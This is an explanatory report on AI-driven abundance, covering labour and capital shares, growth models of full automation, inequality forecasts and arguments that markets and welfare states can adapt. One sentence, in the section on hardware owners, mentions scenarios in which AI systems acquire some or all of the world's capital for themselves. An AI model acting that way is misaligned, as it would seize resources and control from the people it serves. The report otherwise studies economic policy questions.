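# Economic Transition under AI-Driven Abundance: Whether Economic Systems Must Change, and Who Decides

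## What is meant by abundance and by an economic system

AI-driven abundance is the prospect that artificial intelligence and robots will multiply what an economy can produce per person. Most people today get their share of output by selling their work, or by depending on someone who does. If machines come to do that work better and more cheaply, most people will lose the ability to sell their work even as their country gets richer. Economists, governments and AI companies disagree about whether wages, private property and the welfare state can cope with this change or must be replaced, and about who should decide.

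In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes that older debates about inequality usually assumed growth was fragile and hard to achieve, so measures to narrow the gap between rich and poor had to justify the lost output. He suspects that AI will upset this assumption. A technology that does most cognitive tasks far better than people could make growth fast and robust, and for the same reason could permanently lower the demand for human work. Society might then get stuck in what he calls the "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality setting", where output is easy to increase but hard to share. On a company page with the same title, Anthropic says this problem arises if AI turns out to be a general substitute for labour, and that nobody can confidently forecast how, or how quickly, that might happen.

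### Abundance and post-scarcity

In this report, abundance means a very large rise in the quantity of goods and services an economy can produce per person. It is defined by quantity rather than monetary value because prices may fall as output rises. *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, has predicted that gross domestic product (GDP) might plummet in a "forever deflationary world". A country could in principle produce five times as much, sell it at a tenth of the old price, and see its GDP halve before adjustment for price changes.

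Post-scarcity is a stronger idea. It means that most goods become so cheap that nobody needs to ration them by price. A public drinking fountain already works this way. Altman's stated goal of making machine intelligence "too cheap to meter" describes post-scarcity for a single good, and it could come true while housing stayed as expensive as ever.

Some things stay scarce however productive machines become. Energy and raw materials are limited, and so is the seafront land in any town. Another limit comes from what people want. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the British economist John Maynard Keynes divided human needs into absolute and relative ones. People feel absolute needs, such as hunger, whatever their neighbours have, and Keynes thought rising output could satisfy these fairly soon. Relative needs are those people feel only because meeting them puts them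 above others. More output cannot satisfy everyone's relative needs, because the standard rises as people in general have more. An abundant economy would therefore still need a way to decide who gets the seafront houses, and if it used prices, it would still matter a great deal who has an income.

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, goes furthest towards post-scarcity. In November 2025 he said that if AI and robotics keep improving, "money will stop being relevant" (Fortune, 2025). At a conference the year before, he had suggested that a "universal high income" would support people in a world without necessary work, but did not explain how. In June 2026 he argued that robots will produce goods faster than the money supply grows, so prices will fall and eventually nobody will need currency (Fortune, 2026). The last step does not follow, because falling prices make each dollar buy more, which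 is a reason to want dollars, and banks can create money whether or not anyone earns wages. *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the investor Vinod Khosla, who accepted the prediction, for 2036, but said money will lose its importance "only if the politics permits this great abundance". Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, who took part in the November 2025 discussion with Musk, joked that Musk was sharing "breaking news"; Gizmodo notes that Huang has elsewhere disagreed with those who expect work to disappear.

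### The three parts of an economic system

An economic system is the set of rules that settle who owns productive assets, what coordinates production, and how income reaches people.

Ownership covers land, factories, company shares and, most importantly for this debate, data centres, robots and AI models. Coordination means matching what is produced to what people want. Market economies do this mostly through prices, the Soviet Union did it mostly through planners, and large firms do it internally through managers. Distribution is how people receive income, whether through wages, rents, dividends, pensions or benefits. Rich countries today mostly combine private ownership with market coordination, and distribute income first through wages and then through taxes and benefits.

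These parts can change separately. *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026) quotes the former US labour secretary Robert Reich, who lists several ways of sharing the gains from AI. One is a basic income financed by high taxes on the profits of America's biggest corporations. This would change distribution but leave the corporations with the same owners and markets. Another is a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund, that would own half of all AI shares and pay every citizen a yearly dividend. This would change ownership as well, though firms could go on competing and setting prices as before. Musk's end of money is a different kind of proposal, because without money there are no prices in the ordinary sense, and something else would have to coordinate production.

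Whether the economic system must change is three questions, about distribution, ownership and markets, and a person can consistently answer yes to one and no to the others. Much depends on full automation, the point at which AI and robots can do every economically necessary task without people. If most of the population could no longer earn wages at that point, distribution would have to change almost by definition, or most people would have no income. It doesn't follow as directly that ownership or markets would have to change. People who say that AI will "end capitalism" often assume, without an argument, that the first change brings the other two.

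### Measuring who gets what

The labour share is the fraction of national income that pays for work, and the capital share is the fraction that goes to the owners of assets. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, said at Harvard in September 2026 that labour has been getting about 60 cents of each dollar of US income, and that its share would fall by about 15 percentage points in an extreme scenario (Zhao 2026, *Anthropic's Chief Economist Looks Ahead to the AI Future*, in Chinese).

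Total pay can rise even as labour's share of national income falls. If that share fell from 60 to 45 cents in the dollar, workers as a group would still earn more than before so long as national income had grown by more than a third. If income had doubled, total wages would be up by half. A much steeper fall is frightening because, with labour's share down to 6 cents, the economy would have to grow tenfold to keep total wages where they were, and even then those wages might go to a small number of people who still had jobs.

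Economists most often measure inequality between people with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). It is the average gap between the incomes of two people picked at random, divided by twice the average income. If half of a country earns $20,000 and the other half $60,000, the Gini is 0.25. If every income rises tenfold, it is still 0.25, so abundance by itself does not change it.

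The capital share and the Gini need not move together. If capital took all of national income and every citizen owned an equal slice of capital, the Gini would be 0. In practice a few people own most shares, so a rising capital share tends to widen income gaps. The two broad responses are redistribution and predistribution. Redistribution taxes income or wealth after people have received it and transfers the proceeds, as when a government taxes company profits to fund childcare. Predistribution changes who owns assets so that incomes are more equal before any tax. For example, a government could give each newborn an account of company shares, and the dividends would later be the child's own income. Anthropic uses "predistribution" for capital accounts that already exist in the United States. It wants more people to be eligible for them and the accounts to be able to hold stakes in AI companies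 as well as index funds (funds that track a whole stock market).

Predistribution and redistribution can overlap. Giving newborns shares is predistribution, but if a tax pays for the shares, it starts with redistribution. The two differ in how long their effects last. A government has to pay a transfer again every year, and any new government can cut it, whereas an asset keeps yielding income to whoever owns it.

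### From Keynes to the AI companies

The idea that wealth on this scale might make existing economic rules obsolete is almost a century old. Keynes first presented "Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren" as a talk to small societies in 1928, including ones at Winchester College and Cambridge, and turned his notes into a lecture in June 1930. The Depression had begun by the time he published the essay in *The Nation & Athenaeum* that October.

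Keynes argued that the gloom of the time was hiding a longer trend. Capital growing at 2 per cent a year multiplies about seven and a half times in a century, and he estimated that technical efficiency was also growing by more than 1 per cent a year. From this he predicted that living standards in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times higher by 2030. That requires growth of only 1.4 to 2.1 per cent a year, so the forecast assumed modest growth, though its consequences would be large. He expected "technological unemployment" along the way, meaning the job losses that occur when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it, but he called this a "temporary phase of maladjustment". Eventually people might work fifteen hours a week, sharing the remaining work as widely as possible, and their lasting problem would be how to fill their leisure.

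Keynes thought that societies put up with many distasteful and unjust customs in the distribution of wealth because those customs help capital to accumulate. He expected people to be free to discard them once accumulation no longer mattered much. He did not say which customs he meant or what would replace them, and he warned that the time had not come and that avarice would have to remain a god for at least another hundred years.

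Incomes in the countries Keynes had in mind did rise severalfold. His forecast about work fared badly, and in 2024 the economist Kaushik Basu called it far off the mark in Project Syndicate's *Economic Possibilities for Our Overworked Grandchildren*. Perhaps relative needs kept people working, or perhaps employers still needed them because each new machine did some tasks and left others undone. The second explanation would no longer hold under full automation, which is why the question has come back. Keynes's essay also leaves open how the gains would be divided, a question the current debate must address. He imagined people eight times better off "on the average", which is compatible with almost any division of the total.

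Machines can now do much that they could not do two years ago, but full automation is still a forecast. By mid-2026 AI models were writing most of the code at major AI companies, and Amodei reports similar gains in mathematics, biology, law and finance. McCrory said in September that the scope of the tasks models can complete on their own doubles roughly every four to seven months, though US unemployment was still only 4.1 per cent.

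Heads of AI companies have drawn large conclusions from this trend. The plainest statement, and one of the earliest, came in October 2024, when Amodei wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* that "our current economic setup will no longer make sense" once AI becomes broadly effective and cheap enough. Until then, he expected comparative advantage to keep people employed. Even if machines are better at everything, it makes economic sense to leave people the tasks where the machines' lead is smallest, as long as machine time is expensive. His guesses about what comes afterwards included a large basic income, which he thought would probably be only a small part of the answer, and a capitalist economy of AI systems that distributes resources to humans. He also allowed that people might remain economically valuable in some way that the usual models miss, and thought that nobody had yet envisioned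 the replacement well.

Altman did not have a remedy either when he spoke at an infrastructure conference on 11 March 2026. He said that societies have learned over centuries to manage scarcity, and that learning to manage abundance instead is "a real change to how capitalism has worked". He argued that capitalism has depended on some balance of power between labour and capital, which shifts if people cannot outwork a computer chip. "I don't think anyone knows what to do," he said. By May he was arguing that fixed cash payments alone would not be enough, and that citizens should hold a stake in AI through public wealth funds or "universal basic compute".

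His company's formal position is milder than such remarks suggest. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), first published in April, says that "incremental policy updates won't be enough". But the full document, as quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, also describes capitalism as an effective if imperfect way to turn ingenuity into shared prosperity, and calls for industrial policy where markets fall short. Fortune (2026) reported that critics saw the ideas as cover for avoiding regulation.

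In June 2025, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, spoke of "radical abundance" and expected new jobs to appear as they usually have, Fortune (2025) reported. In July 2026, he asked in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* what "new economic models" a post-scarcity world would need, and added that technologists alone should not settle the matter. Shortly before, two economists at his company, Jacobs and Imas (2026), had evaluated eleven candidate policies in *Economic Policy for AGI*.

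All these people sell AI, so when they predict that it will overturn the economy, they are also advertising their product. Their predictions are better evidence of what the companies expect, or want others to expect, than of what will happen. But others share the concern. More than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, signed the statement that Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced on 13 July. It calls for research and for new policies and institutions, but not for a new economic system, and its supporters differ in emphasis. Ajay Agrawal, one of the organisers, speaks of choosing how to "re-architect our political and economic systems". The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu would rather redirect the technology to benefit workers.

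The proposals now in circulation come down to five answers:

- Adapt: rely on markets and existing welfare states to adjust, as they have to earlier technologies.
- Pace the technology: slow automation down, or steer it towards tools that make workers more useful.
- Tax and transfer: leave assets in private hands and share the income, for instance through a universal basic income, a regular and unconditional cash payment to everyone.
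- Spread ownership: give everyone a stake in the productive assets, through public funds or personal accounts.
- Replace the system: put other institutions in the place of markets and private ownership, as post-capitalist writers propose.

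## The case that full automation separates income from work

The argument is that workers have become much better paid over the past two centuries largely because machines needed operators, so adding machines made workers scarcer and more valuable to employers. If machines could do everything people do, adding more would no longer have this effect. Most income would then go to the owners of machines, and ownership of capital is spread far less evenly than the ability to work.

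Economists who have modelled full automation mostly agree that it would shrink labour's share of income towards zero. They disagree about whether wages would fall, because they make different assumptions about what else is scarce.

### How readily capital replaces labour

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily firms can swap capital for labour. If the price of capital falls 10 per cent relative to wages, firms use about 5 per cent more capital per worker when the elasticity is 0.5, and about 20 per cent more when it is 2. A delivery company with one van per driver has an elasticity close to zero, because a spare van would stand idle. If the vans drove themselves, every extra van would add deliveries and the elasticity would be very high.

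Economists often write this as a production function with a constant elasticity:

Y = A × (αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and A is the general level of technology. The weight α sets how much of production relies on capital, and the elasticity σ equals 1/(1 − ρ). If competition pays each input what one more unit of it adds to output, the ratio of capital income to labour income is:

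α/(1 − α) × (K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

Accumulating capital lowers the capital share when σ is below 1, because the exponent is negative, and raises it when σ is above 1.

Suppose capital starts with a third of income, so the ratio of capital income to labour income is 0.5, and the capital stock then grows tenfold while the number of workers stays the same. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the exponent on capital per worker is −1, so the ratio falls to 0.05 and the capital share to about 5 per cent. With an elasticity of 2, the exponent is 0.5, so the ratio rises to about 1.58 and the capital share to about 61 per cent.

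| Elasticity | Output (start = 1) | Capital share | Wage (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.43 | 5% | 2.04 |
| 1 | 2.15 | 33% | 2.15 |
| 2 | 2.96 | 61% | 1.72 |
| Infinite | 4.00 | 83% | 1.00 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, the owners have ten times as much capital but earn about 80 per cent less from it in total, because each unit earns 98 per cent less. With an elasticity of 2, workers' share of income drops from 67 to 39 per cent, but their pay rises by 72 per cent. Even if capital and labour are perfect substitutes, wages stay the same. Adding capital can never lower wages in a model with only these two inputs and constant returns to scale (doubling both inputs doubles output), so a fall in wages must have another cause.

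Most estimates of the elasticity cited in *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) lie between 0.5 and 1.5. The paper's own estimate for the United States is 0.92. With an elasticity below 1, capital accumulation alone should have raised the US labour share slightly, but the share fell from 67.8 per cent in 1987 to 58.4 per cent in 2019. Economists have variously attributed the fall to technology, globalisation, weaker unions and market power. In the formula above, technology can lower the labour share by raising α, which happens when machines take over tasks.

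Autor and Kausik prove that the labour share at which wages are highest depends only on the amount of capital per worker. They estimate that the actual share is above that level in all twelve rich countries they studied, so further automation should raise wages there. By their estimate, the falling labour share contributed about 16 per cent of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. I would not rely heavily on that number, because it depends on the units in which they measure capital.

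Their formula contains the logarithm of capital per hour worked, so counting capital in thousands of dollars instead of dollars would change the answer. The theorem avoids this problem but assumes competitive markets. If the labour share falls because firms gain market power, wages fall too.

### What makes wages themselves fall

Wages can fall once some capital does the same work as people. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) models this by adding one term to the production function. Industrial economies produce with capital and labour, F(K, L). After full automation they would produce with F(K, L + M), where M stands for AI computing power and robots that can replace workers one for one. If M grows faster than ordinary capital K, each worker and machine has less equipment to work with, and the wage falls. If K keeps pace, output can grow indefinitely while the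 wage stays where it was.

*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) describes a middle ground between today's economy and perfect substitution, in which AI raises wages but lowers the labour share. This happens when the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour is between 1 and 1/α, where α is the weight of ordinary capital. If α is one-third, wages fall only when the elasticity exceeds 3.

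*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models how an economy might reach full automation. It divides work into very small tasks and ranks them by how much computation a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task below a threshold that rises over time, and only people can do the rest. The tasks complement each other, so output falls if any goes undone.

Automation raises wages at first, because plentiful machines take over some tasks and workers concentrate on the rest. But each further step crowds the same workers into fewer tasks and spreads the machines over more. Labour stops being scarcer than capital when the fraction of tasks that machines can do reaches K/(K + L), where K is the amount of capital and L the amount of labour. With ten units of capital per worker, that fraction is 10/11, or about 91 per cent. In one example with strongly complementary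 tasks, total wages rise until machines can do about 80 per cent of tasks, then soon fall by about 85 per cent. Rising wages are therefore weak evidence that a collapse isn't coming, and the collapse can happen while some tasks still require people.

Saving pulls in the other direction, because new capital makes workers scarce again. Korinek and Suh simulate this race in four scenarios:

- Business as usual: machines take over 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, and some always remain. Output grows by about 2 per cent a year and wages roughly keep up.
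- Full automation in 20 years: wages rise slightly, then collapse before machines can do the last tasks. Output growth settles at 18 per cent a year.
- Full automation in 5 years: wages collapse after about three years, and growth takes off sooner.
- A burst of automation that leaves a long tail of human tasks: wages collapse, then start to recover around year nine, once enough capital has accumulated.

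The simulations start with 4.6 units of capital per worker and machines doing 61 per cent of tasks, which reproduces a labour share of 66 per cent and implies a wage of about 1.4 units of output. After full automation the wage falls to 0.5, the output of one unit of capital, so workers lose nearly two-thirds of their pay while the economy grows rapidly. The 18 per cent growth rate also depends on this 0.5. It is half of what remains when 10 percentage points for depreciation and 4 for impatience are subtracted from 50 per cent. If a unit of capital produced 0.3 instead, growth would be 8 per cent. The simulations illustrate a mechanism, and their growth rates shouldn't be read as forecasts.

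The wage collapse depends on tasks running out, or nearly running out, faster than capital accumulates. If there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be, machines will eventually be able to do all of them, and wages will collapse however much people save. If there is no limit, wages can grow forever, provided that machines take over the remaining tasks slowly enough, which with the parameters above means less than 18 per cent of them a year. Jobs that society reserves for people, such as judge or priest, could protect wages in the same way as tasks that machines cannot do.

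Two extensions of the model push wages in opposite directions. In the first, production also needs a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, whose owners receive 10 per cent of income. Wages then peak after about ten years even under business as usual, and labour stops being scarce after 25 years. In the second, AI automates research as well as production. Better technology makes each unit of capital more productive, and wages eventually rise too because they cannot fall below what a unit of capital earns. Korinek and Suh think both forces are likely to matter but do not combine them in one model.

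Someone has to finance the new machines, and if workers supply part of the saving, automation might slow itself down by destroying their incomes. In the model in Edhan and Hellman's *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), automation can finance itself once the saving from capital and "artificial labour" (AI that works like a person but that investors can own and multiply) covers the cost of further automation. Total labour income can then shrink because fewer jobs remain, even if average pay in those jobs holds steady or rises, so average wages among people with jobs could be a poor warning sign.

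### Wages once computation can replicate any work

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is more optimistic about wages but reaches the same conclusion about labour's share. He assumes that people eventually learn to do every kind of work with a finite amount of computation, and that the supply of computation grows without limit. He divides work into bottleneck work, such as producing energy and food, which must grow for the economy to keep growing, and supplementary work, such as hospitality and live performance, which can stay fixed while the economy grows.

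Computation eventually takes over all bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it too. Comparative advantage doesn't prevent this, because if only people did a bottleneck task, the rest of the economy would grow faster than the task's output, and its price would rise until it was worth automating. Once it is automated, a person's work is worth the computation it saves. If the computation needed to replace a translator for a day could otherwise produce $100 of goods, a day of the translator's work is worth $100 to an employer, however rich the economy becomes. People may keep some supplementary work to themselves, but they can't earn more from it than it would cost to automate.

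In this model, more efficient computation does not lower wages if the improvement applies equally to all work. Halving the computation needed for every task also halves the computation needed to make the goods that workers buy. People lose out when replicating their own work comes to require less computation while replicating other work does not.

Restrepo proves that total wages after full automation would be at least as high as before. Workers could in principle set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so a competitive economy must pay them at least that much as a group. Wages fall in Korinek and Suh's scenarios because their workers also use ordinary capital, whereas Restrepo's proof treats computation and human skill as the only scarce inputs. In those scenarios, automation raises the rental price of capital from about 0.16 to 0.5 per unit. A worker with 4.6 units of capital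 used to produce about 2.1 units of output, but renting that capital at the new price would cost 2.3, more than the output is worth. Restrepo acknowledges that his argument fails if the AI-free zone must compete for other finite resources, though he expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy. He also notes that the combined total of wages and returns to those other resources would still rise, but people who own none of those resources might not share in that gain.

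Labour's share of income goes to zero because human work is worth a fixed amount of computation, while the total amount of computation keeps growing. The theorem gives no date for this. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second, that all the world's computers can perform about 10^21, and that the total might one day reach 10^54. Even at the lower estimate, eight billion brains perform tens of thousands of times as many operations a second as today's computers can. However, replicating someone's work may take far less computation than replicating their brain, as when a pocket calculator does arithmetic, so labour's share could fall much sooner than this comparison suggests.

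How wages change during the transition to full automation depends on what limits automation. If computation is the limiting factor, firms automate gradually, total wages rise throughout, and workers have time to move between tasks. If computation is plentiful and algorithms are the limiting factor, each breakthrough takes effect at once. Wages for a skill then drop suddenly when machines can do the last task that required people with that skill.

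*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) strengthens the case for stagnant wages by modelling AI that improves as it gathers data. When tasks complement each other, the economy shifts towards work that AI has little data on, which tends to be the work people do. This helps workers at first, but doing the work produces the data that AI needs to learn it. But Restrepo's own model implies rising wages if AI does science too, because better technology then multiplies the output of both people and computers. Output still rises faster than wages, and labour's share disappears.

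### Why owners of hardware would receive nearly all income

If workers receive almost none of an economy's income, it might go to the companies that own the AI models or to those that own the machines running them. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) distinguishes between these two groups. In its model, output requires physical capital and cognitive work. Physical capital includes computer chips and robots as well as ordinary equipment and buildings. Cognitive work comes from people, AI software or both. The two inputs are complements because cognitive work supplies the instructions that physical capital carries out, so neither is useful alone.

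In the first of three main scenarios, AI remains a tool that people must use. In the second, AI can do some essential tasks alone, but others still require people. Human thought remains scarce in both, so the share of income going to AI software rises for a while and then falls to zero, leaving labour and physical capital to divide the income. Output rises much more along the way in the second scenario, and inequality may stay high for longer.

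In the third scenario, AI can do every essential task without people. Cognitive work is then no longer scarce, since anyone with enough hardware can run another copy of the software. Hardware becomes the bottleneck, and physical capital's share of income approaches 100 per cent. In the earlier formula, if physical capital starts with a third of income and its elasticity of substitution with cognitive work is 0.5, its share rises to 83 per cent when cognitive work grows tenfold relative to hardware, and to 98 per cent when it grows a hundredfold.

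A low elasticity, which protected workers when their labour was the scarce input, here protects the owners of hardware. The result also requires cognitive work to keep growing faster than hardware, which is in tension with the paper's baseline assumption that the two grow at the same rate in the long run. Equal growth would hold their income shares constant, and a substantial part of income could still go to software or its owners.

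Software companies could still do very well during the transition. Growiec and colleagues expect the AI share might rise sharply before hardware becomes the bottleneck, especially if AI can operate much of the equipment that already exists. Inequality could overshoot in that period, because even fewer people own AI companies than own capital in general. Their analysis assumes that human owners stay in control, but they briefly describe two scenarios in which AI systems acquire some or all of the world's capital for themselves, which would make the division of income among people a secondary problem.

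### From a high capital share to extreme inequality

In the December 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel explain why they expect capital to end up in very few hands. They start from Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, which argued that wealth tends to concentrate over generations unless wars, spendthrift heirs or heavy redistribution interrupt the process. The rich save more of their income than the poor, and they earn higher returns because they can afford better managers and have access to more investments.

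Trammell and Patel think this was wrong about the past because capital and labour complemented each other, so when the rich accumulated capital, they lowered their own returns and raised other people's wages. They compare capital owners to people who own all the oases in a desert. If every owner digs new ones, water becomes so cheap that the owners' combined income falls, as it did for capital owners in the example with an elasticity of 0.5.

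Trammell and Patel offer several kinds of evidence that capital has not easily replaced labour in the past. The capital share in rich countries has mostly stayed between 20 and 40 per cent for centuries. A review they cite, covering 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, found that capital in the United States does not easily replace labour. Inventors have also concentrated on saving labour, which suggests that labour was scarce. If capital had been able to replace labour all along, accumulating capital could have sustained growth on its own, and each technical advance could have permanently sped growth up. Instead, the leading economies have grown at a fairly steady rate. Piketty cites contrary evidence that the capital share dipped in Britain and France in the mid-twentieth century, when capital was scarce. Trammell and Patel suggest other explanations, including the unusually strict regulation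 of capital at the time.

Full automation would remove the correction, because more robots would no longer raise wages much or make existing robots less useful. The rich could therefore keep accumulating without lowering their own returns. Trammell and Patel define full automation as a state in which machines can make every good and service, or a close substitute for it, and capital is abundant. People might still work, and their wages "may even be very high". The argument is about income inequality and would hold even if nobody were poor.

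They start with a US Gini coefficient of 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth (corrected from 0.83 after the source withdrew its report). If everyone held the same mix of assets, the income Gini would rise to about 0.75 as the capital share approached 100 per cent. But housing makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and an ordinary house contributes nothing to making robots or running data centres. Company shares are more likely to gain from automation, and their ownership is more concentrated. The wealthiest 1 per cent of households own 54 per cent of publicly traded shares, and the poorer half own 1 per cent. The Gini for share ownership would be 0.9 even if holdings were equal within each wealth group, and because they are unequal, the true figure is higher. Ownership of private start-ups is even more concentrated.

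This is why Trammell and Patel suggest an income Gini of about 0.95, though the number is an illustration, not a calculation. A country would have a Gini of 0.95 if 5% of people split all the income equally and everyone else had none. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

Inequality would settle at that level only if everyone faced the same tax rate, saved the same fraction of income, earned the same return and had no shocks to their wealth. Unequal saving alone could push it higher. Suppose two families start with equal fortunes and live entirely off their investments, one saving 80 per cent of its income and the other 60 per cent. If both earn 5 per cent a year, the first family would be about 1.6 times as rich as the second after fifty years. At 20 per cent, which they might earn in a fast-growing automated economy, it would be almost six times as rich.

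Small investors may also earn lower returns than rich ones. Private companies' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent, and small investors can rarely buy into these companies while they are growing fastest. AI might narrow this gap by making it easier to value private companies or to pool small savings, but Trammell and Patel doubt that the gap would disappear. New founders have regularly displaced old fortunes, but that would stop if the entrepreneurs were AI systems that rich families owned and passed on.

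The prediction of ever-rising inequality therefore depends on more than full automation. The differences in saving or returns must also persist for generations, property rights must survive, and governments must refrain from taxing capital heavily and progressively. Trammell and Patel consider such taxes essentially the only way to stop inequality from continuing to rise. The forecast of a very high capital share requires only machines that can replace people in every essential task and enough capital to build them.

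## The case that markets and welfare states can adapt

People who see no need for a new economic system make two separate arguments. One is that people will still earn wages in the market even after machines can do most work. The other is that, if wages do disappear, rich countries already have ways to support people without them.

### Three paths for labour's share

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, answers Trammell and Patel with a standard growth model. Albrecht, an economist, finds it plausible that AI will make capital a much better substitute for labour and that capital's share of income will rise as a result. He doubts that it will approach 100 per cent, and sets out three paths:

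- Historical: capital and labour complement each other, extra capital soon earns less, and capital's share stays at around 30 to 40 per cent.
- Transition: capital replaces labour more easily and its share climbs to 50, 60 or even 70 per cent, but at some point investors stop adding to the capital stock and the share levels off.
- Zero labour share: capital grows without limit, and wages shrink to a negligible part of income.

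He thinks Trammell and Patel jump from easy substitution straight to the last path. The transition might take a long time even if labour's share eventually fell to zero.

Albrecht argues that labour's share of income can fall to zero in only two ways. Either capital and labour are perfect substitutes, so that people have no comparative advantage in anything, or capital keeps growing faster than labour forever. Perfect substitution need not lower wages, though, so labour's share vanishes only if machines also become extremely cheap or numerous. The argument therefore depends mostly on whether investors would keep building machines.

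Investors need a return that covers the value their equipment loses and also compensates them for waiting. Albrecht puts the compensation for waiting at 3 to 5 per cent a year. AI equipment loses value quickly because a chip that still works perfectly is worth much less once a better one goes on sale. Albrecht suggests that wear might take 5 per cent of the equipment's value each year and obsolescence another 20 to 30 per cent. If equipment loses 30 per cent a year and savers want 3 per cent, the next machine must earn 33 per cent a year, however many machines already exist. If the return drops below that, accumulation stops and workers keep some share of income.

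Obsolescence is a weaker obstacle than it looks, because the progress that makes old machines lose value also makes new ones cheaper. A robot that costs $100,000 and earns $20,000 a year returns 20 per cent, well short of the 33 per cent required in Albrecht's argument. If the price of an equally good robot falls by 25 per cent a year, someone who buys one a year later gets 27 per cent, and someone who buys the year after that gets 36. If progress then stops, obsolescence stops too, and the required return drops to about 8 per cent. Accumulation is more likely to end because robots earn less, as they might if land or energy runs short or buyers have little use for more of what robots make. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, capital earns 50 per cent a year after full automation, which is more than Albrecht's argument requires, but nobody knows what the real figure would be.

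Even the transition path would be a huge change. If capital's share levelled off at 70 per cent, labour's would have halved from about 60 per cent to 30, and the economy would have to double in size before workers as a group earned what they do now. That would take about 35 years at 2 per cent growth and ten years at 7 per cent. Albrecht agrees that this would be transformative, but argues that familiar policies would still work because governments could tax or subsidise wages and training would pay off.

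### Essential tasks that only people can do

Automation can raise the value of whatever work it leaves to people. Economists call one version of this the Baumol effect, after William Baumol. Suppose a worker can either make ten chairs a day or give ten haircuts, so a haircut costs the same as a chair. New machines then let the worker make 100 chairs a day. Barbers must now earn as much as chair-makers or they will change jobs, so a haircut costs as much as ten chairs. If people still buy one haircut for every chair, haircuts grow from half of all spending and employment to 91 per cent, and the automated industry shrinks to 9 per cent.

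In the same example, people can afford only about 82 per cent more chairs and haircuts than before, even though chair-making became ten times as productive.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, build a growth model around this kind of constraint. Production requires many tasks, each of which goes to machines or people, whichever is cheaper. The tasks are "weak links", meaning that total output can't exceed what the scarcest one allows. Take ten equally costly tasks with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between them. If machines could do five of them in unlimited quantities, output would only double, even though half the work had become free. If machines could do nine, output would rise tenfold, and all the income would go to whoever did the tenth. (Both figures assume that nobody moves into the remaining tasks, which would raise output further.)

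Jones and Tonetti use the model to explain US growth since 1950. They estimate that, at any given task, machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people. If businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, 87 per cent of the later growth in total factor productivity (output per unit of capital and labour combined) would not have happened. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to measure which tasks machines had taken over, a step they describe as "heroic".

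If AI continues the historical pattern, growth in their model reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes in the model become infinite in about 2060, once machines take over the last weak links. Jones (2026) gives an example of a remaining weak link in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. Computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes much of the gap between economists' modest growth forecasts and AI companies' dramatic ones to this assumption about bottlenecks.

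Weak links protect workers only while machines can't do them, and a high price for a task is a strong incentive to automate it, as Restrepo argues. Workers also benefit only if the scarce link is human work. If it is electricity or building land, the income will go to the owners of power stations and land. If it is a skill that few people have, most workers will see little of the money.

### Work that people want a person to do

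Some jobs may stay with people even though machines could do them. *What will be scarce?* (Imas, 2026), by a Google DeepMind economist, opens with the example of Starbucks. The company could have automated much more of its coffee-making, and for a while it cut staff and added machines. It then decided this had been a mistake and began hiring more baristas, because customers stayed longer when the service was more personal.

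Imas expects many jobs to move into what he calls the relational sector, where the person providing a service is part of what the customer pays for. He includes teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare, hospitality and live performance. As automated goods become cheap, people have more money left over, and they spend differently as they get richer. Farming employed about 40 per cent of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2 per cent today, because people can eat only so much. Imas cites Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, who attribute over 75 per cent of such shifts between sectors to rising incomes and the rest to changing prices. The richest fifth of American households spend 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, but the ratio is much larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. By his count, relational services already employ nearly 50 million people in the United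 States.

He also has experimental evidence for his view that people see AI products as endlessly reproducible. When he and Graelin Mandel asked people to bid for art prints, being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44 per cent but that of an AI-generated print by only 21 per cent. This result may not apply to nursing, though, because a patient may care more about getting well than about who or what provides the treatment.

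Trammell replied in a comment under the essay that rich people have spent more than poor people on human performers since the Dark Ages. We are now hundreds of times richer than people were then, he wrote, yet performers still get almost none of our spending. He thinks this is because inventors kept coming up with new things to buy that didn't need a performer. If that continues, we can infer little from the habits of today's billionaires about what ordinary people will buy when they are equally rich.

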